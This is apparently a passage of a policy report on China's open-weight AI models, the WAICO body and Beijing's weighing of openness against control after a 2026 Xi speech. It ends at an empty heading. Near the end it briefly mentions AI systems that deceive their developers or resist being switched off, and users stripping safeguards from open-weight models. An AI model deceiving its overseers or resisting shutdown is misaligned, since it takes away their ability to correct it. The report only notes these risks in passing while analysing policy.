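In the digital loop, a lab publishes a model, other developers adapt and improve it, and the next lab starts from the improved version. Labs therefore avoid repeating one another's most expensive training. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the output of its own R1 model and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini. Smaller companies can also specialise. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small one for describing videos, which ByteDance had built from Qwen.

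The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. Cheap models let a manufacturer put AI on a production line, and engineers then improve the model with data from the line that nobody could collect from the internet. One of Luong's examples is a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras feed an AI inspection system. Repair rates there fell by 20%, which saves the factory more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

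Small models connect the loops because developers around the world keep producing them and factories can run them without the most advanced chips. Luong concluded that American export controls on chips slow the training of frontier models but have little effect on this second kind of progress.

The digital loop is well supported, since Chinese labs do build on each other's work. But labs in other countries can use the same models, and Sequoia wrote that Western labs were using Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data. A developer also learns less when people download its model than when it runs the model for them, because people using a downloaded copy don't automatically send anything back.

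There is less evidence for the physical loop. The Guangdong case shows that a factory saved a modest amount of money, but not that its data improved anyone else's model. Factories have reasons to keep such data to themselves. Tang Jie of Z.ai complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

The physical loop is also difficult to use as an explanation for Xi's speech because it does not depend on foreign access to Chinese models. A Chinese factory needs a model it can download in China, and it gains nothing directly when a bank in Frankfurt downloads the same model. Beijing could therefore block foreign downloads and keep the physical loop going. Only the digital loop gives Beijing a reason to leave the models open to the world, and even that reason is limited, since Chinese labs could still share with each other if foreign downloads were blocked.

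### Whether America lacks a cheap open alternative

Schaefer thought the opportunity was especially large "in the absence of cheap, open U.S. alternatives". In July 2026 such alternatives were missing only among the strongest models. Anyone could download smaller U.S. models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss (released in August 2025), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (March 2026) and Google's Gemma, and run them for the cost of the hardware.

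They were also popular. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a benchmark for models of similar size, so that tiny models would not dominate the comparison. Among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the benchmark's downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of the benchmark.

The American terms were not generally stricter than the Chinese ones either. Lambert (2026) said in *Open Language Models*, an October lecture at Harvard, that gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use the same permissive licence as Qwen, and that Nvidia goes further than releasing weights by publishing much of Nemotron's training data.

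Schaefer had a point about the largest models, though. Meta had been the main American champion of large open models, but in 2025 it withheld its biggest Llama 4 model, and reports suggested that the next one would be closed. In almost every month from January to August 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese lab was bigger than anything American labs had released, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's analysis of its own site. A company that wanted to run a near-frontier model on its own machines had to choose a Chinese one.

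That changed somewhat in the second half of the year. Meta returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, although its licence sets the same revenue threshold for hosting companies as K3's. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in November. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, measured the remaining gap between open and closed models. He took each open model's score on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

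On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Americans who insisted on a domestic open model were therefore about three months further behind the closed models than those who used Kimi.

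These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also pointed out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap using a different index, with the best open models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

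By Raschka's numbers, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 27 July, so it matched a closed model from April. Ergo matches one from June. By December, Amazon was therefore giving away a model that was stronger on this index than the Chinese one that had alarmed Washington in July. Schaefer's premise has weakened since the speech, though the best open model is still Chinese.

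American companies showed in July that they valued access to Chinese models. After K3 appeared, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter entitled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity and the coding company Replit, and OpenAI signed a later version. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Replit's president, Michele Catasta, hoped Chinese models would "apply some price pressure" on a market where every company was spending heavily.

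Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claim that open weights favour defenders over attackers in cybersecurity.

Forlini was sceptical of the high-minded language on all sides and noted that everyone involved had a business interest in preventing a ban. Replit wants cheaper models, and OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, including Chinese ones. Nvidia's interest counts against the idea that Chinese models pull their users onto Chinese hardware, since the world's leading maker of AI chips evidently expected to gain from those models.

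According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban by September and decided against it. The reach of Chinese models in the American market therefore depends on American politics as well as on Beijing, and a strategy that relies on that reach could fail even if Chinese policy stayed the same.

### State strategy or company choice

The main objection to Schaefer's reading is that it gives Beijing credit for decisions that companies made for their own reasons. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) traces much of that year's progress in Chinese open models to that release. By Luong's account, the government began to present China as the world's provider of open AI after DeepSeek's success.

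The companies had good reasons of their own:

- They were short of chips. A lab that can't get enough of them struggles to serve many customers through an API, but if it gives the weights away, others can run the model for it.
- They were short of money. China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, by one estimate that Luong cites, while four American companies spent at least $350 billion. (Another estimate put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion.) Building on each other's open models saved them some of the cost of training.
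- They were short of attention. Moonshot and MiniMax were little-known startups until their open models became popular, which helped them attract staff, investors and customers. MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Still, the state was involved from early on. The 2017 plan made openness a basic principle, and the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Local authorities also offer cheap electricity to data centres, although that helps closed models just as much. Luong, whose paper has "China's Open AI Strategy" in its subtitle, called it "an open question" whether the approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity".

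Defenders of the strategic reading can reply that it doesn't matter who started the open releases. As Graham Webster argued, the Chinese government can stop a release whenever it likes. So far it has let the important ones go ahead. K3 is the best example. Officials had eleven days to intervene between its announcement and the release of its weights, and did not, even though the commerce ministry was then consulting companies about limiting such downloads. Moonshot also published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

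This reply shows that Beijing tolerates open releases and probably sees some benefit in them. It doesn't show a strategy, because an undecided government would have behaved the same way. Better evidence would be a case where a company's interests and Beijing's diverged, such as officials pressing a developer to publish its best model when it wanted to keep it closed, but Luong gives no such case.

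The distinction matters to anyone who relies on these models. If openness is mainly Beijing's strategy, the state has a reason to subsidise developers that can no longer afford to give their models away. If it is mainly the companies' choice, then even if Xi still recommends openness, they may stop once they are well known enough to sell access instead.

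## The reading that China is offering other states an alternative to American AI

The usage figures behind Schaefer's argument describe developers, who mostly pick a model because it is cheap and good enough. Eleanor Olcott and Joe Leahy (2026) focused more on governments in their Financial Times article on the Shanghai speech. They argued that China was offering developing countries an alternative to American AI, and reported that analysts thought many of those countries would find the offer hard to refuse. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried the article in Arabic on 29 July, under a title that means "China uses AI diplomacy".

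On this reading, Chinese companies supply the technology as open models, and the Chinese state trains people to use it. Olcott and Leahy described the offer as one of China's most ambitious attempts so far to build an international order that the United States does not lead. The United States has been leaving international organisations, and China has tried to fill the gap with initiatives on infrastructure, security, development and now AI.

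### The evidence for an offer

Much of the evidence concerns what China did before the speech. Under the Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015, Chinese companies helped other countries build telecoms networks, cloud services, mobile payments and surveillance systems. Olcott and Leahy say about a third of the roughly 150 countries in the Belt and Road programme have joined it. China therefore already has equipment and contacts in many of the places where it now wants to promote AI.

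The Financial Times also cited Chinese foreign ministry data showing that top leaders discussed AI far more often in meetings with foreign counterparts after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Some of that rise would be expected without a strategy, since leaders everywhere were talking more about AI. But China also opened an AI application centre that year with ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, to work on infrastructure, open-source platforms and training.

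Experts quoted in the article disagreed about how much China stood to gain. Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, thought China was attempting what it could not do twenty years ago, when American liberal values shaped the early internet. Kevin Xu, founder of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, expected the AI market in three years to look more like the smartphone market. He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would still make the most money, as Apple does with its closed system, while open models, many of them Chinese, would occupy a position like that of Google's Android. The comparison may overstate the Chinese labs' prospects, because Google retains Android users through its app store and services, and no Chinese lab has anything similar abroad.

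Chen, Hall and Baptista of Reuters gave a similar account in *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), published by AsiaOne on the day of the speech. They wrote that Xi had cast Beijing as the champion of a new global AI order and presented China's open-source models as a global public good. They also quoted Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which the day before the speech had described China as building "another order" around an open-source AI ecosystem, in answer to what Chinese state media call an American "AI Iron Curtain".

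The agreement between news organisations is weaker evidence than it seems, because they relied partly on the same person, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy. He appears in the Financial Times article, the Reuters story and the Associated Press report by Ng and Chan (2026), *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. Chen told the Financial Times that China wanted most of the world to depend on its technology instead of America's, and that it had suddenly given poorer countries an excellent plan B, perhaps a better one than plan A.

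The speech supports only part of this reading. Xi made pledges to developing countries and recommended open source, but in separate passages, and he named no Chinese model. The reporters connected the pledges to the recommendation, and they had some reason to. At a UN meeting in Geneva earlier that month, Chinese officials had promoted low-cost open models as a way to narrow gaps in access, according to Reuters.

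At the September summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for cooperation on language models, applications and training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). This proposal gives the Financial Times reading more support than it had in July.

### What Xi promised

Xi's pledges, as listed by Ma and Zhang (2026) in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, a Global Times article, were:

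- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars over the next five years
- AI application centres with six groupings: BRICS, ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League, CELAC (a bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a security bloc that includes China and Russia)
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

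The training pledge is small. It offers 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's current members other than China, even if no one else received any. That could train a few officials and engineers in each country, who might then favour the tools they learned on, but it could not staff a national AI industry.

The centres could matter more, but the list gives no budgets or opening dates for them. If the new centres resemble the ASEAN centre, the obvious precedent, Chinese companies and officials will use them to help foreign organisations set up particular systems. Many buyers need that help more than they need another AI model.

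MAZU is the most concrete pledge because the system already exists. Chinese officials unveiled it in 2025, and over the next year weather and disaster agencies in more than 40 countries used its products through cloud platforms, according to Ma and Zhang. Xi's figure of 30 countries is lower, so he presumably meant more than cloud access. At the opening ceremony, the China Meteorological Administration presented a "satellite AI box" and said it marked a move from sharing forecasts to helping other countries make their own.

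MAZU, a weather service, also shows why China's offer appeals to governments with little interest in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, since early cyclone warnings save lives whoever supplies them. But MAZU is not an open-weight language model, so its success would be weak evidence that open models win countries over.

### What a country can take without asking

China's offer combines model weights that anyone can download with things that China has to keep supplying. A startup in Kampala, a bank in Frankfurt and the US Army can all download Qwen on the same terms, whether or not their governments have signed any agreement in Shanghai. Beijing therefore cannot easily use the weights to reward friendly states, although the draft export rules of October 2026 would give WAICO members easier terms for some technology.

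Everything Xi pledged needs Chinese money or staff. China can expand the training courses, application centres and MAZU for countries it likes and cut them for countries it doesn't. This makes them more useful for diplomacy than open model weights, and they also create more ordinary dependence.

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) presented Kimi K3 as a way to give less developed countries affordable AI, and reported that its API cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5's. For a country with few servers, that price matters more than the free weights, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3. But a ministry that uses the API has no more control over its data and access than an OpenAI customer has. For more control, it must run the model itself or choose a host it trusts, and for most poor countries that means using a much smaller model.

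Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to look abroad. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended WAIC, reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese customers pay little for text models and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from other countries. Lizzi Lee (2026) argued in a Financial Times opinion article that, with demand at home weak, cheap models that spread quickly help Chinese companies find the foreign customers they need to pay for their investments. China's offer to poorer countries is probably both generous and a way to win customers.

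### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization gives China's offer a permanent institution. China proposed the organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Ten of the signatories were African and twelve Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and others included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Graylin noted that no major Western democracy had joined. India, a BRICS member, did not join either.

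*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance on AI, in keeping with the purposes of the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim.

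These are aims rather than powers, and neither announcement mentions who will pay for WAICO, how members will vote, or whether it can adopt rules that bind them. All three matter for the Financial Times reading. If China pays for most of WAICO and hosts its staff, China will have a large say in the work whatever the voting rules are. If members can only adopt recommendations, WAICO will shape technical standards slowly, by getting people used to them.

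WAICO was also still getting started in November. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would push for the organisation to begin operating, with a focus on training and practical cooperation for the Global South (Xinhua, 9 November).

Graylin described two views of WAICO. One is that China wants to set standards and lock in users before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* called it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and academics. WAICO, a separate organization founded nine days later with its own headquarters, could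 draw attention and money away from that process.

The other view is that WAICO would complement the UN's work. At the Geneva meeting, Guterres proposed a global fund to help poorer countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, and WAICO's agenda has similar aims. Guterres also attended the signing in Shanghai. Graylin thought the first view was right about China's intentions and the second was right about what WAICO would do, and recommended that other governments take part as observers instead of boycotting it.

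That advice seems sensible while WAICO has so little to boycott. But it is too early to say what WAICO will do, because it has published no programme and could still become either thing. Olcott and Leahy similarly said that many Chinese initiatives start with a vague name and few details, which Beijing fills in over the years with agencies and agreements.

### The American offer

American officials dispute that they are offering poorer countries less. They argue that countries gain from AI by using it, and that heavy regulation slows this down. According to MeriTalk, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that regulation by sector and use "best allows adoption", with existing rules updated where the technology requires it. Under this approach, a health regulator would oversee AI in hospitals and a transport regulator would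 oversee self-driving cars, with no need for a new body to regulate AI as a whole. Kratsios also recalled Vice President J.D. Vance's effort a year earlier to move the international discussion from safety to opportunity.

The same view explains why Washington has not founded a rival to WAICO. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, said in June that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). He was open to working with other countries on specific dangers such as cyberattacks. The administration set out its alternative in the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had supported by mid-July.

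The United States also promotes its AI abroad, through an export programme that President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government supports the ones it selects with financing and diplomacy. A health ministry with few engineers might well prefer such a package to free model weights, because the suppliers are responsible for making it work. But the ministry would then depend on American suppliers for everything from chips to applications, and American critics see the same kind of dependence in China's offer.

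Washington launched a third American initiative, Pax Silica, in late 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and other inputs that AI needs. Its members include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, India and the Philippines, according to Ng and Chan, and Olcott and Leahy counted 24 in all. George Chen called WAICO China's answer to it, but Pax Silica brings together countries that make or mine something the AI industry needs, while most WAICO members would be customers. A country such as Laos has little to contribute to a chip supply chain, so the United States mainly offers it the export programme and the argument against regulation.

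### Counting signatures

In July, Washington seemed to have more support than Beijing, with 35 countries behind the AI Opportunity Statement and 29 in WAICO. A person familiar with the American position told Reuters that only Kazakhstan was in both, and argued that this showed most of America's partners had not endorsed China's initiative.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also joined WAICO on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and on 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. One more country may have signed in between, or the July count may have left out China. WAICO is now larger than the American group was in July, but the American group may have grown too. George Chen told the Financial Times that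 China planned to double WAICO's original membership, and it is not close to that yet.

The comparison is poor in any case, because WAICO is based on a treaty that members must ratify, while the American statement is a declaration. By China's own account, it was the first to ratify the treaty, in November. A government gives up very little by signing either document and doesn't have to buy anything. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister to sign in Shanghai and its leader to hear Xi speak, and it still supports the American statement.

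Some signatures are also weak evidence of what a country prefers. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under American sanctions and were never likely to be large customers for American AI. The signatures of Vietnam and Georgia are more informative, because both countries have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina collection before those two signed, wanted to see "sign-on from a broader range of countries" as evidence that WAICO was gaining ground. The later signatories broaden the range a little, but none is a rich democracy.

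What countries build and buy is better evidence than what they sign.

### Uganda, Singapore and Malaysia

Uganda's case best fits the Financial Times reading. In 2025 the developer Ernest Mwebaze tested American and Chinese tools for an AI system he was building for the country's many languages, and the Chinese tools did better, according to 环球时报's *美媒：当非洲人遇上中国AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese translation of a New York Times report. The resulting model, Sunflower, builds on Alibaba's Qwen3, and one Ugandan coffee grower uses it to exchange information about crops and farm management.

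China's state radio summarised the same New York Times report, which drew on interviews in Uganda, Kenya and other African countries. Developers wanted a model that would run reliably on limited hardware, and cared more about cost, control of their data and ease of adaptation than about where the model came from. Several compared using a Chinese model to owning a house and using a closed American one to renting. They did not have to spend millions of dollars training a model from scratch, and once they had downloaded one, they paid for little except servers. State radio had an obvious interest in this story, but the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua also summarised the report and named low cost and flexibility as the attractions.

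The house comparison is about open and closed models, whether Chinese or American. A Ugandan developer can also "own" a copy of Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Owning is not always cheaper, because servers cost money even when idle, while an API customer pays only for each request. Owning makes sense for a service with steady use or for a language that the closed models handle badly.

According to state radio's summary, Chinese companies also gave African developers free computing credits and hands-on engineering support, while developers complained that American AI companies offered almost no local services. Cloud companies everywhere use free credits to win customers who will later pay, so the credits are probably the part of this offer most likely to lead developers from free models to paid Chinese services.

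Chinese companies also built many of the telecoms networks that these developers use. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Zheng (*China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, 2026) that Huawei's existing infrastructure and lower costs gave China a significant advantage in developing countries. He thought the real competition was over which parts of the American and Chinese AI stacks those countries would adopt.

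Singapore adopted only the model from China's offer, and did so without taking sides between China and the United States. AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A compressed version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so using it requires no Chinese chips or cloud services. Singapore's engineers can also retrain models and switch to another supplier when a better one appears, as they had already done.

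Malaysia found Chinese chips harder to endorse than Chinese models. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run AI servers with Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale and have access to a DeepSeek model. The minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. The US Commerce Department had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

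Washington can more easily pressure a government over thousands of Huawei servers, which are visible and made by a company under sanctions, than over a file on someone's laptop. Open models may therefore be the easiest Chinese technology for a cautious government to accept, so accepting them is weak evidence of where it will buy the rest. American companies, above all Nvidia, still dominate the hardware, which Olcott and Leahy identified as a related weakness in China's offer.

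### Doubts about the offer

Many of the doubts about China's offer come from people who would never have used it. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, made this point about Xi's promise that AI should not undermine other cultures. Policymakers in Washington "are primed to dismiss lines like this", she wrote, "but they are not the target audience". Most countries have no frontier AI lab, and their leaders worry more about missing out on AI altogether. American scepticism about China's motives does not meet their need for models and training, so they will judge China's offer against whatever else they can get.

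That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the offer must fail because it sounds insincere in Washington, but it doesn't show that the offer will succeed in Nairobi or Jakarta. Costigan also doubted that the intended audience would find it sincere. China's claim to be a developing country is becoming harder to sustain as it grows more powerful, and nothing in the documents released around WAIC was likely to convince anyone that Beijing would put equality and diversity ahead of its own political preferences. Beijing is unlikely to support the kind of cultural diversity in Costigan's example, Taiwan, which is building its own language model from government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models.

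Schaefer raised a more practical doubt, that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology "haven't historically been particularly successful". Schaefer still found this offer more attractive than most, because developing countries can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules that others wrote. China also faces less competition now, and even a mediocre organisation can do well without rivals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Washington was retreating from international work on cyber and AI norms and cutting its spending on cyber diplomacy. Graylin suggested watching for two things that would be better evidence than another signature: WAICO's first work programme and a request for observer status from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

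Calcalist's *Will China's AI boom rewrite the global order?* warned that widespread use of Chinese models could give the Communist Party a channel for spreading propaganda and collecting sensitive information. The risk of data collection applies to Chinese chatbot apps and APIs, but not to downloaded weights run on machines that are cut off from the internet.

Propaganda is harder to rule out because a model's political tendencies are in its weights. Graylin reported that Chinese regulators still focus on ensuring that AI output follows state content rules and avoids sensitive topics, so a developer abroad who downloads a Chinese model may get some of that censorship too. Lee pointed out that users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, and developers can likewise retrain a model to remove censorship, but they have to notice it first. A team that adapts Qwen to give advice on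 coffee plants has little reason to test its answers about Taiwan, and little harm may follow if it never does, but a ministry that puts the same model into schools should test them.

Lee was more worried about slow effects, and thought that countries adopting Chinese AI today would gradually absorb China's approach to technical standards and governance. This is plausible for countries that also take the training courses, centres and cloud credits, but less convincing for those that only download a model, as the ease with which Singapore changed suppliers suggests. Lee also acknowledged that China's approach to governance is at an early stage and divided among many overlapping bodies, which makes it difficult to export.

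Defenders of the offer reply that dependence on American companies is worse. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian published an argument that a country cannot build national infrastructure on a service that a foreign government can switch off by changing its export laws. After the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, no promise from an American company can fully remove that risk.

Countries that build on Chinese models still depend on China for the next version. Olcott and Leahy warned that there is no guarantee Chinese companies would keep their models open if they came to dominate, and noted that Alibaba and ByteDance had already closed their flagship models as they came under more pressure to make money. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) called the combination of Chinese models and China's ideas on governance "a potent offering", but warned that the limits on foreign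 downloads then under discussion in Beijing would make the models less appealing.

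## The reading that the balance between openness and control was undecided

In warning about download limits, Chatham House assumed that Beijing could still impose them after Xi recommended open source. Webster argued in August that it could, because the speech had settled nothing about open weights. Webster wrote that the Chinese government supports open models, puts equal emphasis on security and control, and "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance".

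Webster was replying to people who took the speech as a promise. On the day of the speech, for instance, Semafor reported that Xi had vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, which goes well beyond what Xi said.

### Two demands in one speech

Webster's main evidence is what Xi said next. Xi's sentence on open source is part of his first observation, and in his second, which is about as long, he demanded that AI be secure, controllable and always under human control. Webster added that the open-source phrase is older than large language models, so Xi could repeat it without deciding anything about model weights.

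On the Trivium China Podcast in late July, Schaefer also noted that Xi "said both things", but gave some weight to their order, because Chinese leaders often list principles by importance and Xi put openness first. The order is thin evidence, and in the Chinese version of the speech, Xi later said that China gives development and security equal weight.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reached a similar view to Webster's for a different reason. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), he wrote that the open-source line restated the status quo and was not "a major update in either direction". He would have expected more from the speech if Beijing were fully committed to open source, because open models are China's biggest selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to other countries.

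Sheehan also pointed to the old saying that opened Xi's conclusion, that a wise man adapts to changes. Sheehan took it to mean roughly that this was the current plan and that China must be ready to change it, but admitted that this might be over-reading. As Irene Zhang pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the saying comes from *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, a record of court debates in 81 BC about how the state should govern those two industries. That source suits a speech about governing an industry, but the saying itself would suit almost any policy on a fast-moving technology.

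### The formula of development and security

Xi has been making this double demand for years. In 2014 he said that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development", meaning that a country needs growth to protect itself and needs order to grow. Officials are supposed to deliver both. Webster wrote that the government knows the two can conflict but "insists on having both anyway".

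The formula therefore gives officials two aims to consider but no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. For example, publishing a strong model wins users for a Chinese company but puts the model permanently beyond the company's control. An official could cite the formula to justify either allowing or stopping the release.

China's government faced a similar conflict when it wrote its 2023 rules on generative AI. Companies wanted to offer chatbots to the public, and regulators wanted to control what the chatbots produced. The rules commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, said the rules laid the groundwork for transparency before and after a model's deployment, and focused on prohibited or politically sensitive content. The State Council told regulators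 to keep prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. Chinese developers later built DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 under these rules.

So Beijing did get a good deal of both openness and control. But the compromise is hard to repeat with open weights. A company that runs a chatbot can keep filtering its answers and change the filter when regulators complain, while a company that publishes weights has to decide what to restrict before release.

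The balance has also shifted over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025) found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in cycles that follow how Beijing sees its technology and economy. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, described part of such a cycle in the DigiChina collection. While Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Lu wrote, officials talk more about safety. On this account, K3's success was a reason to expect more control, though weak demand at home gave Beijing a reason to be lenient with its companies.

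### What officials mean by "loss of control"

The specialists who found something new in the speech found it mostly in the passages on risk. Arcesati identified Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI, and stressed that Xi had made it in public. Sheehan found the closing language much stronger than the usual official talk of "agile governance". Lu noted the placement of safety, which Chinese leaders used to leave to the end of their remarks or mention dutifully in a list.

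Before the conference, on 8 July, Xi told a meeting of scientists in China that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In the same speech, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), Xi put AI first among the fields in which China was producing major original results.

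Other parts of the Shanghai passage were less new. Xi's list of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely follows his January speech to the Politburo, in which he also said new industries should be both free enough to thrive and well managed. He had already asked for AI laws and risk monitoring in April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation of a state media summary.

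Sheehan warned that Chinese officials use "loss of control" (失控) for more than an AI system acting against its operators, which is what the term suggests to many Western readers. In the 2010s, the related word "controllable" loosely meant that the state controlled the technology. From the early 2020s, officials also wrote explicitly about humans losing control of AI, and they now use the same vocabulary for industrial systems. The term would cover an AI controller that made a chemical plant malfunction, even if the AI had not turned against its operators.

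The phrase "always under human control" is more specific. Sheehan traced it to a 2021 AI ethics document from a science ministry expert committee. Chinese officials then put it into Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so this part of the Shanghai speech was already standard.

Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is newer, and Sheehan believed it first became prominent in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example from flaws in a model or poor training data. Secondary risks are the wider harms that follow when people use or misuse it, which could be catastrophic according to the framework. A medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose because of bad data poses an inherent risk, while a criminal who uses a sound model to attack a hospital creates a secondary one. Publishing a model's weights makes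 both kinds of risk harder to manage.

### Doubts that Beijing shares the safety researchers' concerns

Arcesati thought the distinction might show that Xi was worried about AI systems behaving unpredictably. But Arcesati saw no clear sign, in the speech or elsewhere, that China's leaders were concerned about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

Arcesati pointed to an essay published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, two days before the speech. The essay, written under the pen name Wen Ping, argues that technology must remain a tool of humans. Wen worries that people will stop thinking for themselves, that work will shrink to labelling data, and that algorithms nobody can question will distribute information and opportunities. These concerns are serious, but a government could address most of them without restricting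 model downloads. Wen does not discuss AI systems that deceive their developers or resist being switched off.

Another reason for caution, according to Sheehan, was that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks" and less with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. Foreign safety researchers may take "emergency response" to mean plans for stopping a dangerous model, when officials may be thinking of a politically embarrassing chatbot.

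Conference attendees came away with different impressions. Triolo called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that the comments "could have been written by me". Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chinese labs generally treated safety as compliance and gave little priority to loss of control, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Both accounts can be right, since Triolo was describing a growing community of safety researchers and Graylin was describing the companies and regulators who decide what gets released.

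Lu left open whether the new emphasis was strategic or opportunistic. China wants other countries to accept it as a leader in AI governance, which gives it a reason to talk about risks that worry them.

Beijing's motive matters because it would shape the rules for open models. If Beijing feared that a model was dangerous, it would want to test the model and might keep the weights from Chinese users too. If it mainly feared losing know-how, it could let Chinese companies download the model and block foreigners. Arcesati could not tell which concern lay behind the reported talks. The Financial Times account, in which officials asked about downloads by foreign users, fits the fear of losing know-how better.

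### Forecasts of tighter rules

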